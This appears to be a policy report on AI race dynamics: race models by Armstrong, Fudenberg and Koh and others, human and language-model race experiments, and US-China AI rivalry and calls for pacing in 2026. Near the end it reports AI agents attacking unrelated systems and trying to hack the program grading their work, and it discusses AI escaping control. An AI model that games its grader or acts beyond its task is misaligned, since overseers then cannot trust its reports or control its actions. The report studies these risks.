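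The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement. Even an agreement would not bring inspections soon, because the draft would set up another group to discuss what verification might involve.

### What inspectors need

Inspectors first need something they can observe. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which countries can make only in specialised plants that leave chemical traces. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that the raw materials are specific and unevenly distributed around the world. Inspectors have much less to look for with biological weapons, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment and the same germs. Germs also multiply, so inspectors can't check for a missing quantity as they can with 8 kg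 of plutonium.

The host country must also be able to let inspectors in without revealing too much. Few other industries use enriched uranium, so a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about the rest of the economy, and covers can hide the design of a warhead. Biological equipment, by contrast, is used throughout medicine and farming, so inspectors might learn how a company makes its most profitable drug, or which diseases a country has no defence against.

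Finally, inspectors must find a violation early enough for other countries to react. Suppose they have a 30% chance each year of finding a secret plant that takes five years to build. The chance that they find it before it is finished is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If a project takes only six months, as a small biological programme could, they may visit once or not at all, and the chance falls to about 15%.

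The Soviet programme lasted for two decades and occupied dozens of sites, so regular visits would have given inspectors many chances to notice something odd. UN inspectors in Iraq after 1991 did make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons, though this took four years and far wider powers than any ordinary treaty would give them. Inspectors would probably miss a small secret laboratory, but they could make it much harder for a state to build a large arsenal.

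CBW Events gives the Convention a major part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. They may also have stayed rare because most armies agree with Nixon that they are not very useful. If so, a scientific advance that made them more precise would put much greater strain on the treaty, which has no inspectors.

Even good inspections can't make other governments act. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its neighbours and the United States had 14 years of warning. They tried talks, fuel deliveries and sanctions, and considered air strikes. The talks delayed the programme for several years, but no government was willing to risk a war to end it.

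## What models and experiments show about technology races

In a technology race, each side gains by being ahead, and developers decide how much danger to accept for speed. The security dilemma leaves out this decision, since states in it decide only whether to arm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the decision for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Later models add luck, secrecy and the passage of time, and two experiments have put people and language models in the developers' place.

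### Giving up safety for speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds its AI first. When µ is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than cutting safety does. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

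If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The expected gain from winning more often equals the expected loss from disaster when s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is larger than en.

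More teams make the race more dangerous. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. Each team therefore adds less risk by cutting corners, but gains just as much from it. With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five. Halving the enmity in the five-team race lowers the risk to 20%.

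The table shows the risk of disaster for the same values of µ and e when teams know more.

| Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks it would avoid if it thought it might be strong. When all capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.1, because with any more caution it could lose to a rival that took none. At that safety level, the leader causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

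Neither result holds in every case. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. With µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. When enmity is low, public knowledge of teams' capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge.

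### Luck and desperate laggards

In this model the highest score always wins, so the slightest lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part in a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives the first state a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20.

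Races usually become more dangerous as decisiveness, m, rises, because states have little reason to cut corners when luck may undo the gain. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy helps. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot one case with high enmity, in which public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and this benefit outweighs the danger of learning that they are close unless small leads decide the race. Whether Armstrong's warning about information holds therefore depends on m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues concede is difficult to measure.

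The examples used to illustrate the model come from the Cold War. In the 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of a missile force they didn't have. The United States, believing itself behind, built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no race, but its neighbours could hardly have built a bomb anyway. These few examples were also chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't test it.

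The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The first to deploy successfully wins, and a disaster hurts both states.

In this model, the danger can be greatest when one state is behind but still has a chance, rather than when the race is closest. If enmity is high and a crude version of its technology might work, the lagging state gambles on it because it expects to lose otherwise. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. A lagging state with no realistic chance gives up, and one that could accept its rival's victory waits.

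Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version before mastering it if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 16%, both states deploy it at every stage and the overall risk rises. Further reductions then lower the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes delay sharing safety findings until the findings make a large difference. That advice would be hard to follow, because scientists would have to know how close governments are to deploying the technology.

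A bargain between the leader and the laggard may work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries without the bomb. In the model, both sides keep the agreement out of self-interest, but when the rewards of being ahead are large, this works only if the gap between them is within a certain range.

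### When rivals would choose to pace

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for pacing, which means advancing a technology only as fast as safety measures can keep up. In the same month, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to.

In their model, each firm advances its capability at any speed between 0 and 1 and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. Even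 if the firms pause, the existing technology stays risky until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at rate a = α − β.

Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold, the discount rate r is 0.12 a year, a is 0.08 and g is 0.5. Both firms start at the threshold and earn 1 a year. If both pace, their profits grow at ga = 0.04 a year, and each firm is worth 1/(r − ga) = 1/0.08 = 12.5. If both race, profits grow at 0.08, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Each firm is then worth 1/(r − a + hazard), which is 10 at a hazard of 0.06 (about a 6% chance of disaster a year) and 16.7 at a hazard of 0.02.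 Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.04.

These values are calculated for firms that both do the same thing, so they do not show whether one firm could gain by changing course alone. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm could. They first consider firms that respond only to current capabilities and the current safety threshold. The table gives the conditions for equilibrium in this case, with α = 0.16 and β = 0.08 as an example.

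| Hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.04 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.04 to 0.08 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.08 | Only pacing |

Below the lower limit, pacing fails because a firm that races alone is sure to do at least as well as if both raced. The danger is the same, and its rival can at best keep level with it. So if the firms do better when both race than when both pace, each will abandon any agreement to pace.

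The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival always races. Giving up one unit of capability costs the firm roughly a share α of its profit and reduces its total exposure to disaster by at most hazard/(1 − g). Racing is therefore its best reply when the hazard is below (1 − g)α. Above that limit, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, even though its rival keeps racing.

Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At a hazard of 0.06, both would be better off pacing, with a value of 12.5 instead of 10, but each will race if it expects the other to race. The gap between the limits is (1 − g)β, so firms can get stuck in a harmful race over a wider range of hazards when one firm's progress takes more profit from the other.

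Greater danger makes cooperation easier in this model, as in Grace's example of a weapon that would destroy both sides. Faster safety research also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the limits fall to 0.02 and 0.04, so at a hazard of 0.06 only pacing can be an equilibrium. The effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily above the threshold. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

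Firms that are already far above the threshold may not stop even when pacing is an equilibrium. In the example with g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.06, two equally advanced firms would pause if safety could catch up within about two and a half years. If it took longer, they would race, because they would lose too much growth while still facing the danger. An agreement that would hold if firms made it early might therefore fail if they made it a few years later.

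### Hidden progress

Firms often develop models internally long before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival may then race too, but the firm that broke its promise keeps its lead and earns higher profits until disaster strikes.

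Between the two limits, pacing can therefore last only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 7.8 years at a hazard of 0.06, but only 1.6 years at 0.045. Secrecy undermines pacing most when pacing is only slightly better than racing, because a small temporary gain is then enough to tempt a firm to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag by reporting progress before release.

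Better monitoring can at first make a race harder to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster even if both are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make early stopping harder to sustain, because a firm that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to go first. Early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is so fast that a rival would follow almost immediately.

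Armstrong's model seems to imply the opposite, since its teams become more reckless when they learn how capable their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, however, learn whether a rival has kept to a slower pace. In practice an evaluator would probably reveal some of both kinds of information, so an agreement might need reports that confirm a firm's pace without disclosing the size of its lead.

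### How much speed rivalry adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies through what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%.

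Gan took the assumed 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to research. The results show how much slower the companies would go if these assumptions were right, but give no evidence that they are.

The model is more useful for separating two reasons companies hurry. Each company wants the commercial prize for finishing first, and each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others, an external effect like the one in the ten-state example. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that share falls to 44%.

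In this model, devoting more computing power to safety is not a substitute for slowing down. Forcing every company to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. One company's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

### An experiment with people

These models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 people. In every round each player chose safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned more. After five rounds, the race had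 a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them.

The winner, or both players in a tie, could lose everything they had earned if they had made unsafe choices. Each player's risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table gives the expected earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, the average length.

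| Player's choice | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109 | 61 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 49 | 27 |
| Always unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12 | 7 |

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction, and the rates of unsafe play at 60% and 90% were almost identical. The researchers later added the 10% version.

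The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. A player who chose unsafe development in just one of the nine rounds, against a rival who always played safe, would win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of losing it would be only 10%. People could therefore take a small, profitable risk even in the version that looked most dangerous.

In exploratory analyses after the registered tests failed, the clearest pattern was that participants responded to their rival's last move. When two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. The table shows that matching a reckless rival gives a higher payoff than playing safe at every level of risk, so this response need not come from fear or anger.

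The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a participant was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out the participant's first choice in the game. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these associations do not establish cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

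### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues ran the same game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

Models and people can behave differently even when their averages are similar. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 54% of the time, close to the human rate. But a rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, did little to predict the model's. People also differed from one another more than repeated runs of a single model did.

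Telling the language models that their company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, instead of very cautious, raised their rates of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. This sensitivity to instructions makes language models poor substitutes for human subjects. It also matters for companies or governments that might use them as advisers, because the wording of a request could determine the advice.

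It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven models. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do better. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time. Those figures don't test Armstrong's claim about the number of teams, because Pham and colleagues also had to change the payoffs when they added players.

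### From these games to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, however, a disaster costs each side only its future profits. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would have more to lose, which should make pacing easier. Pacing should be harder if most of the harm would fall on other countries, as in the ten-state example. Stafford and colleagues find that a capable laggard can still be dangerous when the harm falls only on the state that causes it, but states then have no reason to deploy early just to prevent a rival's accident. The human experiment included only private losses, so it provides no evidence about how people treat a danger to everyone.

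States also compete for different rewards than firms do. Two firms can both profit when both improve their products, but if two armies improve equally, neither may gain anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, β is then nearly as large as α, and the lower limit falls towards zero. Pacing would be better for both states at almost any hazard, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to the same upper limit as before. States in a purely military contest may therefore have the most to gain from an agreement and still fail to reach one.

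More players make restraint harder to organise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most capable developer determines the danger, so a third state that raced would endanger the other two even if they kept their promises to each other. Stafford and colleagues' main findings still hold with a third state. In some of their cases, a race with two leaders and one laggard is safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader.

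Most of these models also assume that everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose one government believes the hazard is 0.06 and the other believes it is 0.02. The second values racing at 16.7 and pacing at 12.5, so it races. The first government's best response is then to race too, although it thinks both would be better off pacing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome this way, and that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Shared research on the size of the danger could therefore be as valuable as a promise to slow down, if both governments believed it.

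A country's leaders may not share its interests. A president who expects to lose office if a rival country wins the race may consider the rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster, even if most citizens would hardly notice it. In Armstrong's model, this amounts to greater enmity, which makes a disaster more likely. Leaders who think only as far as the next election also discount the future heavily. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, heavy discounting favours racing if the hazard rises as the technology moves further above the safety threshold, because the worst dangers come later.

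Verification is probably a bigger problem for states than for firms. A company must eventually release a product to earn money from it, which limits how long it can hide its progress. A military programme can stay secret for much longer, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. Rival states may discover a broken promise only after the lead has become too large to close.

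## The contest over advanced AI

The United States and China make nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. American officials often call this rivalry a race, while Chinese officials mostly avoid the word. The label matters because a government that believes it is racing may accept more risk to get ahead, and its rival may then start racing too.

### What each government wants

The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A year before the plan, a congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

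China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its recent plans focus more on using AI than on reaching AGI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 90% of the economy to use AI agents and smart devices by 2030. It is one of a series of such plans, while the US government has published no formal plan for its digital economy as a whole, according to the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026).

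Chinese officials also talk about safety and cooperation. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said in May 2026 that China and the United States should work together to develop AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September President Xi Jinping told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). These statements are weak evidence of restraint, since a country that is behind has good reason to favour limits on the country that is ahead. Chinese companies' stated goals can also be much like those of American companies. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was AI far more capable than people.

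Whether this amounts to a race depends on the definition. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say a country is racing if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. By that definition, they thought no race had begun. They add that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), they and Matthew Rendall still judged that China did not appear determined to race.

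The rivalry over advanced AI is real, although Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, competition over chips, models and computing power has not eased, even though both governments want to keep talking.

### How large the American lead is

In late 2026 the best public Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and outsiders know little about Chinese companies' unreleased models.

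A lead of a given number of months matters more when progress is faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every eight months, a model eight months ahead can complete tasks twice as long. If it doubles every four months, a model with the same lead can complete tasks four times as long.

The gap looks smaller on other measures. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) says that the gap in performance fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The figures come from Stanford's AI Index, which used ratings from a website where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. These ratings have no natural zero, so the percentages are hard to interpret. At a rating of about 1,370, a 2% gap means that people prefer the better model's answer about 54% of the time. That is nearly a tie, but most people's questions are too easy to show which model is better at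 research or cyberattacks.

The gap in computing power is much larger. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing capacity in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China had about 15%, although the dataset covered only a small part of the world's total. A country with few chips can build a good model but cannot run as many copies of it as a country with more chips. China leads in industrial robots, installing more than half of the world's new ones.

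### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the argument for it in four premises:

1. Companies can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI before its rivals gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. Other countries' security then depends on who has that power, and an authoritarian government might use it to make its rule permanent.
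4. At least one rival is racing or soon will.

If all four are true, a country that holds back only gives its rival the lead. The second premise rests on the idea that AGI could do most work, including scientific research, and that a country could run millions of copies of it. Faster research would bring better weapons. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

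Supporters of racing add that AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so getting it sooner would save lives. They also argue that slowing down would do little for safety, because researchers learn the most about controlling advanced AI by studying it.

The argument concerns what is good for one country. To show that the world should want the United States to win, the argument's supporters would also have to show that American dominance would be much better for people elsewhere. Many Americans believe this, but a citizen of a third country might prefer that nobody had such power.

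Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument as a game. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of two countries.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table understates the dangers of a race, so they lower the value from 2 to 1 for the outcome in which both race. This change alone does not refute the case for racing, because 1 is still better than the 0 a side gets if only its rival races.

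They therefore also argue that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose the rival races with a probability of 90% if the country races, but only 50% if it holds back. With the lower value, racing is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, and holding back is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. With these payoffs, restraint is better whenever it reduces the chance that the rival races by more than about 33 percentage points. The reasoning is sound, but the exact threshold means little because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

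Nobody knows how much American restraint would influence China. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own. But Chinese leaders would have less reason to believe they are in a race if American leaders stopped saying there is one.

### Dangers for the winner

A country could win the race to build AGI and still suffer a catastrophe. The best-known danger is that AGI pursues goals its makers did not intend and escapes their control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four others: a small group could use AGI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, rapid change could make institutions collapse, and people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lost control without any single failure causing it. Better technical methods for controlling AI would directly address only the first of these five dangers.

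Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If a country develops AI twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value, because they depend on the developer being able to stop when it finds a danger, and racing makes stopping harder. Supporters of racing can answer that AI will do a growing share of the safety research. That may help with technical problems, but better models will not enable parliaments and diplomats to work twice as fast.

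*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concentrates on war. Governments can't measure AI capabilities as easily as they can count missiles, so two rivals may each believe they would win. A country might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. That fear would give it a reason to attack while its nuclear weapons were still a deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligent AI could overcome the countermeasures available to nuclear powers, but a government could act on the fear even if he is right.

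The same technology could reduce the risk of war if it helped governments monitor agreements or avoid misjudging each other. Racing makes these uses less likely because it leaves rivals less time to agree on them.

### Whether a lead would last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt the second premise, that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else. If AI improves in small steps, no single step may be enough to bring dominance. A country whose AI is at level 30 might easily defeat a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can catch up by copying published ideas, training their models on the leader's answers, or stealing the leader's model. Experts generally rate AI companies' protection against theft at two or three on a scale of one to five, and only a five would stop the most capable governments.

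A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power would get much less work out of it than the rival would. It may also be out of date within months if AI research begins to accelerate itself. Amodei, whose proposals are discussed below, believes this acceleration began in the summer of 2026.

Abiri, a professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the spread of AI to attack what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that this belief assumes that the lead will last, that rules slow innovation significantly, and that faster innovation makes the country safer. If a rival catches up within a year, the country has given up its safeguards for very little.

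Rapid spread also weakens part of Abiri's case. American rules cannot stop criminals from downloading a dangerous Chinese model, and if such a model is only months behind American ones, the rules mostly delay the danger. But a delay of a few months can be valuable if software companies use it to fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them.

Abiri argues that rules need not slow innovation and cites evidence from environmental regulation, including a 2017 review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But carmakers had years to adapt to emission standards, while a three-month safety review would use up almost half of a seven-month lead. The third assumption is the weakest, because cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI would all harm a country that removed its own safeguards, whether or not it was ahead.

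### Export controls and Chinese substitutes

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The chip rule applied to products that exceeded limits on both processing speed and how quickly chips exchange data. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, reduced the data rate of its chips for China from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and kept selling there. A year later the government extended the rule to these chips.

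By then Chinese companies had bought many of the modified chips. DeepSeek trained one of its main models on 2,048 of them, and in January 2025 it released a version that came close to the best public American model at reasoning. Some people concluded from this that the controls had failed, although DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban and never money.

Smuggling has weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the chips directly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled, PBS News reported. He said the company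 itself had complied with the controls.

American policy has also changed direction several times. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, and then allowed it in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing speed. The government would take 25% of the sales, which NCUSCR calls a "chip tax". The decision brought the government money and pleased Nvidia, but it reduced the lead the controls were supposed to protect.

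China has bought few H200s. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the lack of orders to China's efforts to make its own chips. He thought China was "probably many years behind". Chinese manufacturers lack the most advanced chipmaking machines, which supports his view, though he has an interest in saying that the policy works. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, where they had been renting computing power.

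The controls seem to have limited the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best models. They also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, much as American and European tariffs led Beijing to create a home market for solar panels. If those suppliers catch up, the United States will have gained some years from the controls but lost its influence over China's chip supply.

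### American oversight of American companies

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of a new model at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

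The government that warned against slowing AI stopped two leading models within days, but it has not explained how it makes such decisions. In November *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secrecy may keep test results from attackers, but it also prevents companies from knowing what standard they must meet and citizens from judging whether officials are protecting the public or favouring a company.

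On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for all AI, however capable. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors will check.

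### Calls to slow down

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate halt.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Little damage resulted, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage,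 a forecast that nobody can test safely.

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real systems, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. But delay could also harm people by postponing medical advances. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

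His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

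Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Axios reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company supported the call to slow down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that companies can build powerful AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

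He also wants to keep advanced chips from China. He argues that this supports the policy of waiting, because a country with a longer lead can wait without falling behind. If the United States is seven months ahead and China does not slow down, two waits of 60 to 90 days would use up four to six months of the lead. Without tighter controls or Chinese cooperation, the United States could not keep delaying for long.

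The controls also make Chinese cooperation less likely. China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry treated one executive's essay as if it were White House policy. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while he tried to slow it down and widen the American lead. That describes Amodei's position fairly accurately. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan in 1946.

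A bargain might offer China something in return, such as access to more chips if inspectors could check how Chinese companies used them. Amodei would probably object that China could later break the agreement and keep the chips.

Other critics think Anthropic would benefit from its own proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese models that anyone can download. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A speed limit could help a company that is already ahead, and small companies find audits harder to afford. But the limits would also restrict Anthropic's most advanced work. Lawmakers have good reason to examine the details, but the dangers could be real even if Anthropic would benefit from the rules.

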